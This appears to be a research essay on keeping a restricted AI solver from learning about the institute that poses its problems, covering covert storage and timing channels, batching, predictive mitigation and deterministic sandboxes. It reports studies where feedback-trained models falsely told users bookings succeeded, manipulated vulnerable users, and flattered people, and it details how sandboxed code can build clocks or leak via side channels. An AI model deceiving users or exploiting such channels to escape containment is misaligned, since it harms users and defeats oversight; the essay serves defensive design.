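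*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits code. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In tests with users, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company is also exploring versions for particular organisations, since training on one group's verdicts fits a model to that group. Such fitting may be good for a programming tool, but the designers of a restricted solver want to avoid it.

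### Learning to please the judge

A model that learns to predict approval may also learn to win it in ways the judges wouldn't endorse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users asked it to book tickets, the booking tool failed, and users disliked being told. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, it gave therapy-like advice, and only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognise these users and encourage such behaviour in them, while behaving well with everyone else. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter the conversations, helped only partly and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

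OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in a real product. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main chatbot models, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

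Meta's emoji experiment had a similar side effect. The chatbot's most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts but scored worse on helpfulness and safety. With too much of this training, the chatbot began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training makes flattery more common. In its model, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers flatter the user, and their higher reward multiplies their probability by 2.7 relative to the other answers. After training, 73% of answers will flatter. With the same multiplier, flattery will still be rare after training if almost no answers flattered at the start.

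Choosing the best of several answers has a similar effect, even without training. Suppose the solver produces eight candidates, each with an independent 10% chance of a flaw that makes it look better than it is, and the institute always picks a flawed candidate if there is one. The institute will then accept a flawed answer 57% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the eight has the flaw.

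Later findings suggest that human verdicts are often a minor cause of flattery in chatbots. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open language models after each stage of training, using three measures of flattery. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the flattery came from earlier training on general text and on example conversations the models learned to imitate.

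In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one in three sets of human comparisons. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and were often largest where agreement was appropriate. The results depended on who judged and how. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while the judges in a dataset designed to study diverse values slightly favoured disagreement.

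These results make it less likely that training on verdicts always teaches a model to flatter, but they are only partly reassuring about a solver. A chatbot has already learned flattery from human writing, so verdicts may add little. A solver starts without that habit and would learn it mainly from verdicts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, which supports keeping such profiles away from a solver.

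The solver would also lack the cues that let Williams and colleagues' model identify vulnerable users. The false bookings are more worrying, because they depended mainly on users being unable to see the error. A solver that didn't know what a human being is could still learn to favour answers with defects the institute doesn't notice, because the institute would accept those answers.

### Judging the answer or the working

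So far the institute has judged only finished answers. Some proposals for safer AI also have people judge how the system reached its answers, hoping to catch bad reasoning before it does harm. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*, discussed what those judgments would reveal about people with Rohin Shah, who led the study of the unbroken vase.

Shah began with the view that how much an AI models people depends mostly on its task and much less on the source of its feedback, so an AI trained to do physics would learn little about people even if people trained it. Garrabrant replied that methods such as debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, require more from people than physics. People must also supervise, and how they supervise depends on a great deal about them.

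Shah agreed, but distinguished feedback on results from feedback on reasoning. Feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, since a prediction in physics is right or wrong whoever checks it. But there seems to be no neat way to judge reasoning independently of people, so feedback on reasoning will carry information about the judges. He guessed that this feedback would multiply the information about humans in a physics system by about ten, though he said he had made up the number. For a system that worked in sales or marketing, he guessed an increase of about 1%, because the task itself already involves so much information about people.

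If the institute also marked each of 30 steps in the solver's working as good or bad, the maximum information in its feedback on one problem would rise about tenfold, from 3.17 to 33.17 bits. How much of this would be about the judges depends on what they mark. Marks on the steps of a formal proof would reveal little about them, while marks on whether an explanation was clear would reveal quite a lot.

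But doing without process feedback is also risky, because a system that learns only from its results may develop an alien way of reasoning that people would find hard to check. Garrabrant thought the two risks were too different to compare directly and wanted more work on the neglected approach, AI that doesn't model people. His main reason was that helpful modelling of people is hard to tell from manipulation. Shah was more optimistic about oversight. The conversation made him slightly more interested in AI that doesn't model people, but he still wouldn't have put resources into it.

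Developers also have practical reasons to want feedback on the process. Cursor uses written feedback in training Composer 2.5, its May 2026 coding model. A single run can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one reward at the end makes it hard to tell which steps helped.

### Checkers, silence and fixed rules

If the human side judges only results, it can reduce what its verdicts reveal in three main ways. It can have a program check the answers, keep its verdicts from the solver, or announce in advance how it will decide. For the institute, a year's verdicts could reveal at most the following.

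| Arrangement | Bits per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People choose one or none of eight | about 3,170 | Their unstated preferences show |
| A program checks answers by rules stated in the problem | 0 | Someone has to write the preferences down |
| Verdicts never reach the solver or its training | 0 | Later problems may give them away |
| People follow an announced rule 95% of the time | about 436 | The exceptions are revealing |

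An automatic checker might verify a proof or confirm that a schedule breaks no rules. If the problem contains everything the checker uses, the solver could in principle calculate the verdict itself, so the verdict reveals nothing more about the institute. The checker also has to choose between answers that pass, for example by taking the cheapest and breaking ties by list order. If a committee chooses instead, its choice reflects its members' tastes. Secret tests also reveal information, since each pass or fail can give away up to one bit about the tests and hence about the people who wrote them.

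Part of this information moves into the problem, since an institute that dislikes long gaps has to express that dislike as a number. But the institute can then review what it is disclosing before the solver sees it, which is harder with a committee's instincts. The solver may still exploit a badly written checker. Shapira and colleagues treat a biased reward from a proof checker or software test as a failure of specification, and one from human feedback as a reflection of the judges' own bias. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give the example of a coding model that splits its code into artificially small functions to score well on a measure of complexity. The solver could learn this bad engineering practice without learning anything about people.

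Withholding verdicts works for any kind of judgement, including taste. Mao and colleagues prove that if verdicts affect neither the training nor the choice of problems, changing them leaves the course of training unchanged. The solver then can't learn from its mistakes, but it may still improve. In one of their experiments, a language model that solved 13.5% of arithmetic problems gained 13.7 points on average after training on rewards that were no better than coin tosses. The gains varied widely between runs, and an earlier version of the same model gained only 2.9 points from the same answers and rewards. Random rewards seem to help mainly when a model already has abilities that it doesn't fully use. Picking the best of the 16 runs by its answers would also add up to 4 bits of information from verdicts, as a later section explains.

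The other difficulty is that the institute acts on its verdicts. In the earlier search for the right weight on split shifts, the solver never saw a verdict but could infer nearly all of them from the next problem. Withholding verdicts therefore achieves little if the institute sends a revised problem whenever it rejects an answer.

A fixed rule suits cases where people still have to look at the answers, perhaps because no program can read the final drawings. The institute might announce that it will accept the cheapest schedule with no more than ten long gaps. If it always did so, the AI could predict each verdict and would learn nothing from it. Only the choice of rule would reveal anything. If the institute picked the rule from a public list of 16, that choice would reveal at most 4 bits, however many verdicts followed.

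Garrabrant had a similar hope for people who supervise an AI. He thought that if they followed a strict enough procedure, well-intentioned aliens should be able to replace them with almost the same results. But real committees make exceptions. If the institute departed from its rule in 5% of cases, its verdicts could carry up to 0.44 bits of information each, or about 436 bits a year. The exceptions would also show the solver where the institute's real preferences differ from its stated ones. An institute dissatisfied with its rule would therefore do better to announce a new one than to keep making exceptions.

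## Rate limits on hidden channels in trusted computer systems

From the 1970s, builders of military computers had a problem much like the institute's. Their machines held secret and unclassified files side by side, and what a program did with the secret files could affect something that a program on the unclassified side could observe. Closing every path between the two sides would have made the machines impractical to use, so the builders estimated how many bits per second each path could carry and set limits.

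### Lampson's confined program

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, such as a tax calculator, on private data. The *confinement problem* is to stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner.

The program could write the data to a file or send a message, but Lampson also listed subtler leaks. The program could encode the data in the bill for its services. If the system refuses to open a file that another program has open, the program could send a bit by opening a file or leaving it closed. It could also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, which changes the machine's speed in a way another program can detect. This last channel is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get a message through unless the effect is exactly zero.

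Under Lampson's rules, a confined program must keep no information from one call to the next, and any program it calls must be either trusted or confined too. The customer must also determine everything that the program puts into the bill or the system load, even if the system has to slow the program down or generate fake disk activity. Lampson expected this to be demanding, so he suggested that customers who could accept some leakage limit the capacity of the remaining channels instead, as the US military later did.

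### Storage channels and timing channels

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines a *covert channel* as any path that a process (a running program) can use to transfer information against the system's security policy. In a *storage channel*, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a *timing channel*, one process varies its use of some resource, and another detects the resulting change in response time. For the institute, a problem's family resembles a storage channel, and the hour it arrives resembles a timing channel.

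Hidden channels can exist even in a system that enforces its access rules perfectly. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalled learning this at a meeting about an experimental secure system, just after he had proved mathematically that the system obeyed its rules. The designer explained that a secret process could signal to an unclassified one by using up the disk quota.

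The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) gives another example. Unix won't delete a directory that contains files. In a secure version of Unix, a user with low clearance can create a directory at a higher level and later try to delete it. A program at the higher level puts a file in the directory to send a 1 and removes the file to send a 0. The user can't see the file but can see whether the deletion fails.

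### From a shared resource to a usable channel

The Center's guide describes how to audit a system for these channels. Analysts first look for shared resources. In one common method, they make a table with a row for each operation a program can request and a column for each internal variable, and mark whether the operation reads or modifies the variable. They also mark indirect reads. If one operation reads *x*, and another sets *x* according to *y*, then the first also reads *y*. A variable may carry a covert channel if one process can modify it and another process that isn't cleared for the first one's data can read it.

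This search can miss channels or raise false alarms. Analysts who relied on the manuals for Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Automated tools report too many flows. In one system, a tool reported 68 flows that it couldn't prove safe, but only 14 caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false alarms.

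The analysts therefore have to construct a scenario for each candidate channel, a sequence of real operations that would send a bit. Typically the sender sets the variable and hands control to the receiver, which reads it, records the bit, does any necessary resetting and hands control back. Some candidates can be ruled out because the conditions they require never arise. The scenario also shows which operations take time, and hence how fast the channel can send bits.

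### How many bits per second

The Center analyzed two channels in Secure Xenix on an IBM PS/2, the directory channel and one that uses the inode table. This table has limited room for entries about files in use. The sender fills it to send a 1 or leaves room to send a 0, and the receiver reads the bit by trying to open a file. The time each bit takes depends on the bit before it.

| Previous bit | Next bit | Inode table | Directory |
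|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18.0 ms | 3,026 ms |
| 1 | 0 | 18.4 ms | 468 ms |
| 0 | 0 | 18.2 ms | 446 ms |
| 0 | 1 | 30.0 ms | 3,056 ms |

Millen's state-graph method, from 1989, treats "last sent a 1" and "last sent a 0" as two states and counts the messages that fit into a given time. Let *N*₁(*t*) be the number of different messages that take exactly *t* milliseconds when the previous bit was 1, and *N*₀(*t*) the number when it was 0. Sending one bit uses up some of the time and leaves a shorter message to send. For the inode table, therefore,

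*N*₁(*t*) = *N*₁(*t* − 18) + *N*₀(*t* − 18.4),

*N*₀(*t*) = *N*₀(*t* − 18.2) + *N*₁(*t* − 30).

For long messages, both counts grow in proportion to *x*^*t* for some number *x*. Substituting this into the equations gives

(1 − *x*^−18)(1 − *x*^−18.2) = *x*^−48.4.

The largest solution is *x* ≈ 1.033563. Taking the logarithm of the number of messages gives a capacity of log₂ *x* bits per millisecond, or 47.63 bits per second.

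Tsai and Gligor's formula, from 1988, is simpler:

*B* = *b* / (*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ + 2*T*_cs).

Here *b* is the number of bits per symbol, usually 1. *T*ₛ is the average time to set the variable, *T*ᵣ is the average time to read it and prepare for the next bit, and *T*_cs is the time to switch between processes, which happens twice per bit. For the inode table these times are 3.05, 12.1 and 3 milliseconds, so each bit takes 21.15 milliseconds and the rate is 47.28 bits per second. The formula assumes that 0s and 1s are equally common, so it averages the four times in the table.

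For the directory channel, the same formula gives 1,749 milliseconds per bit, or 0.572 bits per second. The guide prints a capacity of 0.512 for Millen's method, but this must be an error, because a capacity can't be lower than the rate of a code that works. The guide's solution for *x*, 1.00051598, gives 0.744 bits per second. This is well above 0.572 because a 1 takes about three seconds and a 0 less than half a second, so a sender can go faster by using a code in which about four out of five symbols are 0s.

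Both methods assume that no other programs are running. This is deliberately pessimistic, because other programs can reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75%.

### Eliminate, slow or monitor

Once designers know a channel's rate, they can deal with the channel in several ways. They can eliminate it by giving each security level a fixed share of the resource, though one level's share then sits idle while another runs short. They can also remove the feature that causes it, but existing programs may rely on that feature, as some do on Unix's refusal to delete directories that aren't empty.

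If elimination costs too much, designers can slow the channel with noise or delays. Many systems number new processes consecutively, so a process that starts two others can tell from a gap in the numbers that somebody else started one in between. That channel can carry 10 to 500 bits per second, but random numbering makes it negligible at almost no cost. Delays work well when the channel relies on error messages, because ordinary users seldom see those errors and so seldom wait. (The next section covers newer controls on timing.)

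The remaining option is to log use of the channel and hope this deters people from exploiting it. But the same operation can be innocent or part of a message, and a sender who encrypts the data first leaves no record of what leaked.

The Orange Book guideline ties the response to the rate.

| Rate in bits per second | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Above 100 | Too high for a system that claims to be secure |
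| 1 to 100 | Reduce where practical, and be able to log its use |
| 0.1 to 1 | Acceptable in most settings, but be able to log its use |
| Below 0.1 | Acceptable in most settings |

The figure of 100 came from the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal displayed it. The guideline allows slow channels because they are often built deep into a system's design, and closing them would slow the machine for legitimate users. By this standard, designers should slow the inode channel if they can, but they only need to log the directory channel.

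The Center conceded that the limits of 0.1 and 1 bits per second didn't follow from any specific policy, and that the right limit depends on what the system protects. Its guide describes an archive of up to 10,000 satellite images, each of about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take more than an hour to leak 0.2% of the archive, so the Center considered the threat negligible. But a 64-bit encryption key that stays in use for eight hours would leak in less than 11 minutes at 0.1 bits per second, so the Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

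The Orange Book also neither required nor recommended adding up the rates of separate channels, although the Center advised evaluators to consider it. Twenty channels of 0.9 bits per second would each be acceptable, but a sender who could use them all at once could send 18 bits per second.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 8500.01E* (2002) replaced the Orange Book, and fixed thresholds have since gone out of use. The US standards agency NIST still has a control under which organisations look for covert channels and estimate their maximum rates. But according to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, none of NIST's baselines, the sets of controls it recommends by default, includes it. An optional addition to the control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*, lets each organisation choose its own limit.

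### Short secrets and slow channels

Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, argued against tolerating covert channels just because they are slow. A malicious user may need the answer to only one yes-or-no question, and a channel so noisy that it leaks a millionth of a bit per second would still deliver that answer in about twelve days. They accepted slow channels mainly where the secret expires first, as with some battlefield information, or where its price is lower than the cost of stealing it. Otherwise they wanted systems with no covert channels, which they thought feasible if each processor handled only one security level.

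Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed that the problem lies partly in the definition of capacity. Suppose a channel carries one bit without error each time someone uses it, but each use takes twice as long as the last. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third 4 and the fourth 8. After *n* bits the total time is 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

*n* / (2ⁿ − 1),

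which approaches zero as *n* grows. The capacity is therefore zero, yet the channel delivers 4 bits perfectly in 15 ticks. At one tick per hour, it would deliver the institute's 10-bit agenda in 1,023 hours, or about six weeks.

Capacity describes the long run, so it suits concerns about very long files. For short secrets, Moskowitz and Kang proposed a *small message criterion*, to be used alongside capacity. The designer specifies the tolerable leakage with three numbers: the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to leak, and the fidelity with which it arrives. A designer might accept the leak of a ten-bit message over a year but not over a day, or accept a garbled copy but not a clear one. The criterion can be tightened for more sensitive data.

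A fixed agenda is an extreme case of a short secret. Because the leak stops at 10 bits, its average rate over an unlimited future is zero bits per second, even if the solver learns all 10 in the first week.

### The institute in bits per second

The institute's problems, arrival times and verdicts can together carry at most 14,560 bits a year. Over a working year of 50 weeks, or 30.24 million seconds, that is about 0.0005 bits per second, about 1/200 of the rate at which the Orange Book called for logging. An evaluator who looked only at rates would have no reason to examine them further, even though the yearly maximum far exceeds the agenda's 10 bits.

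In the example with two possible agendas, each problem leaks at most 0.029 bits and one arrives every 8.4 hours on average, so the rate is at most about a millionth of a bit per second, as in Proctor and Neumann's noisy channel. Yet in the small message criterion's terms, the institute leaks a 1-bit message with 97.8% fidelity in 100 problems, or five weeks.

A sensible rate limit should depend on the size of the secret and how long it must stay secret. Dividing the size by the time gives the rate at which the whole secret could leak in that period, and a safe limit would have to be lower than this rate.

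| Secret | Size | Must last | Rate that could leak it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 64 bits | 8 hours | 0.0022 bits per second |
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 bit | 1 day | 0.000012 bits per second |
| The institute's agenda | 10 bits | 50 weeks | 0.00000033 bits per second |

The institute could reveal information more slowly by posing fewer problems a week, though each problem would reveal as much as before. At two problems a week instead of 20, the solver in the two-agenda example would need 50 weeks to reach the same accuracy. The delay helps if the institute will have moved on to another agenda by then, but it makes little difference if the institute keeps the same agenda for ten years.

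### A permitted flow with no deliberate sender

The military methods also fit the institute poorly because an audit looks for communication that the policy forbids, whereas the institute is supposed to send problems to its solver. In the table of shared resources, analysts label a flow "L" if the two processes have a legal channel between them, and then disregard it. They would therefore disregard the institute's entire query stream.

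Lampson did consider one kind of permitted message, the bill. He thought suitable restrictions on the bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that could still be enough to reveal the institute's agenda. Millen distinguishes covert channels from *information hiding*, in which two parties are allowed to talk but hide something forbidden in the conversation, for example by altering the last two bits of every pixel in a picture. The institute's problems are closer to information hiding, except that nobody at the institute is trying to hide a message in them.

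Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* takes the maximum leak rate over everything the sender might do, because a malicious program would try to get as close to that maximum as possible. In the two-agenda example, a treacherous clerk could leak the agenda's full bit in a single problem by posing only scheduling problems under one agenda and none under the other. Staff doing their ordinary work leak about 1/34 as much per problem. A capacity estimate for the institute therefore will not understate the leak, but it may be far too high.

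Other users' activity can also hide what one user does. Millen gives the example of a machine with a single switch that any user can flip. An observer checks the switch to learn what a second user did, but a third user may have flipped it too. If the third user is equally likely to have flipped it an odd or an even number of times between checks, and the observer doesn't know which, the observer learns nothing about the second user. If the third user's flips are predictable, the observer can learn up to one bit per check. Sharing the solver with others hides a department's activity in a similar way, but only while the solver can't tell who posed which problem.

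Monitoring is also less useful here, because logging is meant to deter people who abuse a channel, and the institute's leak has no deliberate sender. Proctor and Neumann thought that most covert channels are harmless in a system with no malicious programs, but they noted exceptions, such as channels that show how busy the system is at each level. The institute's leak is this kind of exception, because ordinary work is enough to cause it.

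### Reading without showing interest

An older problem with secure databases is closer to the institute's situation. Users with high clearance may read files at lower levels, but reading a file can reveal what interests them. Databases often lock a file while someone reads it, so that nobody can change it meanwhile. A lower-level program can then detect the lock by trying to write to the file.

Lampson suggested that the system make a copy when another program tries to change a file that a confined program is reading, so that the writer never detects the reader. Proctor and Neumann describe a method without locks, in which the reader checks after reading whether the file has changed and starts again if it has. If the file is long and changes often, the reader may never finish.

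Moskowitz and Kang discuss a payroll system in which a secret program reads employees' hours from records at a lower security level. The records system must not be able to detect who reads the hours or when, so it can't wait for the payroll program to read them before resetting them each week. It can keep old versions, but storage is limited, so it may delete one that the payroll program hasn't read yet. Moskowitz and Kang assumed that the payroll program could send its read request without revealing it, but noted that people still disagreed about how to do this.

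All these remedies rely on the data already existing, so that reading it needn't change anything the lower level can see. The solver's answers don't exist until it computes them, and it can't compute them without the problem. To read as discreetly as the payroll program does, the institute would have to get answers to every problem it might want solved and then look up the useful ones in private.

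## Batching and fixed schedules as limits on what timing reveals

Although the solver has to see each problem, the institute can hide when the problem came up by waiting to send it.

Arrival times can reveal a good deal about the people who pose the problems. If problems stop every evening and for two days in seven, those people probably need rest and follow a weekly schedule. A burst every March suggests a deadline. A single problem at three on a Sunday morning is probably an emergency, and its content shows what the institute considers one. The timing of reactions to the solver's own answers may reveal even more. A revised problem ten minutes after an answer probably means that one person read the answer and disliked it, while a gap of three weeks may mean that a committee met.

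Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that an attacker who carefully measures how long a computer takes to perform private-key operations may be able to work out the key, often with little computation.

### Random delays

An obvious remedy is to delay each problem by a random time. Suppose the institute has two equally likely agendas. Its staff finish problems at 2 p.m. under the power-grid agenda and at 3 p.m. under the drug-design agenda, and the solver knows this. The institute delays each problem by 0 to 12 hours, with all delays equally likely. Problems then arrive between 2 p.m. and 2 a.m. under the power-grid agenda, and between 3 p.m. and 3 a.m. under the drug-design agenda.

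One problem in twelve arrives in an hour that only one of the two agendas allows. The rest fit both, so after one problem the solver guesses right only 54% of the time. This rises to 79% after ten problems and to more than 99% after 50, which take two and a half weeks to arrive.

Delays drawn from a bell curve have no such sharp edges, but the solver can average the arrival times. Doubling the spread of the delays then quadruples the number of problems the solver needs, which slows the leak but doesn't stop it. Coron and Kizhvatov, who studied random delays in embedded software, proposed judging such delays by how many measurements an attacker needs to break the system.

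A delay that protects one program may fail to protect another. In *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, Wei, Harris and colleagues tried to identify programs' secret inputs from running times, with three guesses allowed. Random delays reduced their success rate from 56.5% to 17% for a program that analyses graphs, but they still succeeded 41.5% of the time against a web browser with the same delays.

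*A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) proposes delaying a program's output by random amounts, chosen so that running times on two nearly identical datasets are hard to tell apart. This limits what the timing of each output reveals, but the total that could leak still grows with the number of outputs.

### Weekly batches

The institute can reveal less by collecting its problems and sending them all at once, say every Monday at nine. The solver then sees only how many problems each batch contains, from 0 to 40. That makes 41 possibilities a week, or about 5.36 bits, and about 268 bits over 50 weeks.

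This is a large drop from 7,390 bits, but two weekly counts have 1,681 possible combinations, enough to give each of the 1,024 agendas its own. A budget cut would still show up as a run of small batches. The institute can hide the counts by padding every batch to the same size with filler problems. The timing then reveals nothing, as long as the solver can't recognise the fillers.

A batch of 40 has room for the busiest possible week, but half the solver's work over the year goes into fillers. Smaller batches waste less work, but problems from busy weeks have to wait for quieter weeks. The table assumes that problems come up evenly through the week and that every weekly total from 0 to 40 is equally likely, regardless of earlier weeks.

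| Regime | Timing ceiling, in bits per year | Average wait before sending | Share of the solver's work wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free timing | about 7,390 | none | none |
| Weekly batches of variable size | about 268 | 3.5 days | none |
| Padded batches of 40 | 0 | 3.5 days | one half |
| Padded batches of 30 | 0 | at most 6 days | one third |
| Padded batches of 25 | 0 | at most 8.4 days | one fifth |

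Programs that always take the longest possible time have similar drawbacks. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* notes that their fast computations must take as long as the slowest, and that they must either discard some data or reveal an upper limit on how much they accept. Padded batches of 40 likewise reveal, though only once, that the institute doesn't expect to need more than 40.

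The average wait understates the delay for work that proceeds step by step. With weekly batches, the earlier ten-problem search for the right weight on split shifts would take about ten weeks. A problem that can't wait for the next batch also breaks the schedule. A single exception could fall in any of the year's 8,400 hours, so its timing can reveal up to 13 bits, more than the agenda contains.

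### Bucketing and coarse clocks

Weekly batching is a form of *bucketing*, in which a system releases its outputs only at set times. Engineers use bucketing for programs whose running time depends on a secret, because an observer then sees only a few possible times, and because it usually adds less delay than making every run equally slow.

In *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, Terauchi and Antonopoulos analyse a login program that compares a guess with the password bit by bit and stops at the first mismatch. Its running time shows how many of the leading bits were right, so an attacker can find a 64-bit password in about 64 guesses. If the program can reply only at intervals equal to the time it takes to compare 16 bits, even 32,767 guesses give the attacker no more than about an even chance of finding the password.

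But they also construct a system with just two release times that doesn't protect the password. The attacker names a position in the password, and the program replies early if that bit is 0 and late if it is 1. The attacker can learn the whole password with sixty-four questions, all chosen in advance.

Bucketing fails here because the attacker's input determines which part of the secret the timing reveals. It works if the system's ordinary outputs are safe and the timing depends only on the secret. Repeating the question then produces the same time, so *k* buckets reveal at most log₂ *k* bits in total.

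The institute doesn't meet this condition if its timing depends on the solver's answers. Suppose it sends a follow-up on the same day if an answer interests it and on the next day otherwise. If each answer would interest the institute under a different half of the possible agendas, the solver can learn the whole 10-bit agenda from ten answers. Variable batches have the same weakness, because this week's answers can affect the number of problems next week, but padding every batch to the same size prevents this.

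Coarser rounding can make a leak worse. *Timing Leaks and Coarse-Grained Clocks*, by Vasilikos, Nielson and colleagues, gives an example in which an event happens at time 2 under one secret and at time 3 under another. A clock that rounds down to multiples of 2 reads 2 in both cases, but one that rounds down to multiples of 3 reads 0 in the first case and 3 in the second, which reveals the secret.

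They prove that in a deterministic system a coarser clock never leaks more if its step is a whole multiple of the old one. Anyone could then calculate the coarser reading from the finer one, so the data-processing inequality applies. An institute that finds weekly batches too revealing could safely change to one batch every five weeks, which would lower the ceiling to about 77 bits. Calendar months would be riskier because a month can begin midweek, and the batches would then show how many of that week's problems came before the first of the month.

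### Predictive mitigation

With a fixed schedule, somebody has to know in advance how slow or busy the system can get. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, proposed a method that can adjust the schedule and still keep the leak below any chosen bound, at some cost in speed. A component called a mitigator controls when outputs leave the system:

1. The mitigator predicts when each output will be ready, using only public information.
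2. If an output is ready early, the mitigator holds it until the predicted time. Its timing then reveals nothing new.
3. If an output is late, the observer learns that the prediction was wrong.
4. The mitigator switches to a slower schedule, for example by doubling the predicted time, and keeps to it until the next miss.

Timing reveals information only when an output misses its predicted time, and doubling the prediction after each miss keeps misses rare. If the first prediction is one second and no output takes more than 300 seconds, the prediction has to double at most nine times.

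*Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, by Zhang, Askarov and Myers, extended the method to servers that answer requests. The mitigator schedules each response by adding the predicted duration for that type of request to the time the request arrives or the time the server becomes free, whichever is later.

After a miss, the mitigator could slow only requests of the same type, but then the leak grows with the number of types. Slowing every type leaks less, but one slow page then delays everything. As a compromise, each type gets *l* tokens and loses one with each miss. While a type has tokens left, only its own misses slow it down. After that, misses on any type do. For *M* requests of *R* types, none of which takes longer than *T*, the timing leaks at most

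log₂(*M* + 1) × [(*R* − 1)(*l* + 1) + log₂(*T* + 1) + 1]

bits. For a fixed *T*, this grows only with the logarithm of the number of requests.

In an experiment with a web page that triggers 49 different requests, sorting the requests into seven types and giving each type five tokens made the page take about 30% longer to load. The leakage bound stayed below 850 bits for 100,000 requests, or less than a hundredth of a bit per request. With only two types, the bound was lower, but the page took almost three times as long to load as it did without protection.

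The institute could manage its batches similarly, starting with padded batches of 20 and changing permanently to 40 the first time more than 20 problems are waiting. The change could happen in any of 50 weeks or never, which makes 51 possibilities, so its timing leaks at most 5.7 bits a year. However, this might not save much work. If the number of problems each week is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, there is nearly an even chance that the institute will have to change in the first week.

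Particular secrets can also leak heavily even when the total leak is low. Wei and colleagues used page-loading times in the Chrome browser to identify which of 200 websites a person had visited. Predictive mitigation reduced their average success rate with three guesses from 69.8% to 10.7%, but they could still identify close to 9% of the sites more than 90% of the time. The method gave the least protection to sites whose loading times fell near a doubling point, and it made some sites easier to identify than they were without it. Similarly, if only a few of the institute's agendas ever required more than 20 problems a week, the change to 40 would expose them.

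### Keeping the solver from telling the time

The institute wouldn't need to disguise its timing if the solver couldn't perceive time. Taking away the solver's clock isn't enough, because a program can build its own. *Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds* (Aviram, Hu and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a program with two threads that run side by side. One thread adds to a counter in an endless loop, and the other reads the counter as a clock. A program can also get more precise times from a coarse clock. Vasilikos and colleagues describe how a program can repeat a short operation after an event, count the repetitions until the clock's next tick, and work backwards to when the event happened.

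Aviram and colleagues proposed removing every internal clock by making execution deterministic. In their operating system, a job's output depends only on its inputs, and parallel threads exchange data only at points the program fixes, regardless of which thread finishes first. An outsider can still time a job, but releasing results on a schedule limits what the timing reveals. On a 12-core machine, programs ran about as fast as on Linux if their threads seldom exchanged data, and more slowly if they exchanged it often.

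Wu and Ford (2015), in *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland*, made this work for existing operating systems. Their system, Deterland, gives programs an artificial clock that counts the instructions they have executed. It bundles all inputs and outputs at fixed intervals, so outsiders learn at most one bit of timing information per interval, namely whether the program finished its share of work on time. The program gets no more timing information than outsiders do. Each exchange with the outside takes two or three intervals, and the slowdown can be under 10% for work that is mostly computation.

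The institute might do better than batching by giving the solver no clock and letting it finish each problem before it receives the next. The solver then can't tell whether an hour or a month passed between problems, so timing reveals nothing, even without delays or padding. The solver still sees the order of the problems. The institute would have to keep dates out of its problems. It also couldn't interrupt the solver with a new problem, because the solver could count the steps it had completed. And it shouldn't use unpadded batches, because their sizes would reveal the 268 bits again.

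This protection depends on the sandbox. A reader of Dalrymple's post on sandboxing, *side channels input versus output*, objected that Spectre, a processor vulnerability, can let sandboxed code read data from outside. Dalrymple replied that such an attack needs timers, shared memory or other features that can behave differently from run to run, none of which a deterministic sandbox provides. Programs on blockchains already run deterministically, because every computer in the network has to reach the same result. Dalrymple thought making machine learning deterministic would take more effort, since graphics processors need careful synchronisation. Padded batches would be a sensible second defence in case the sandbox fails.

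### What is still in the batch

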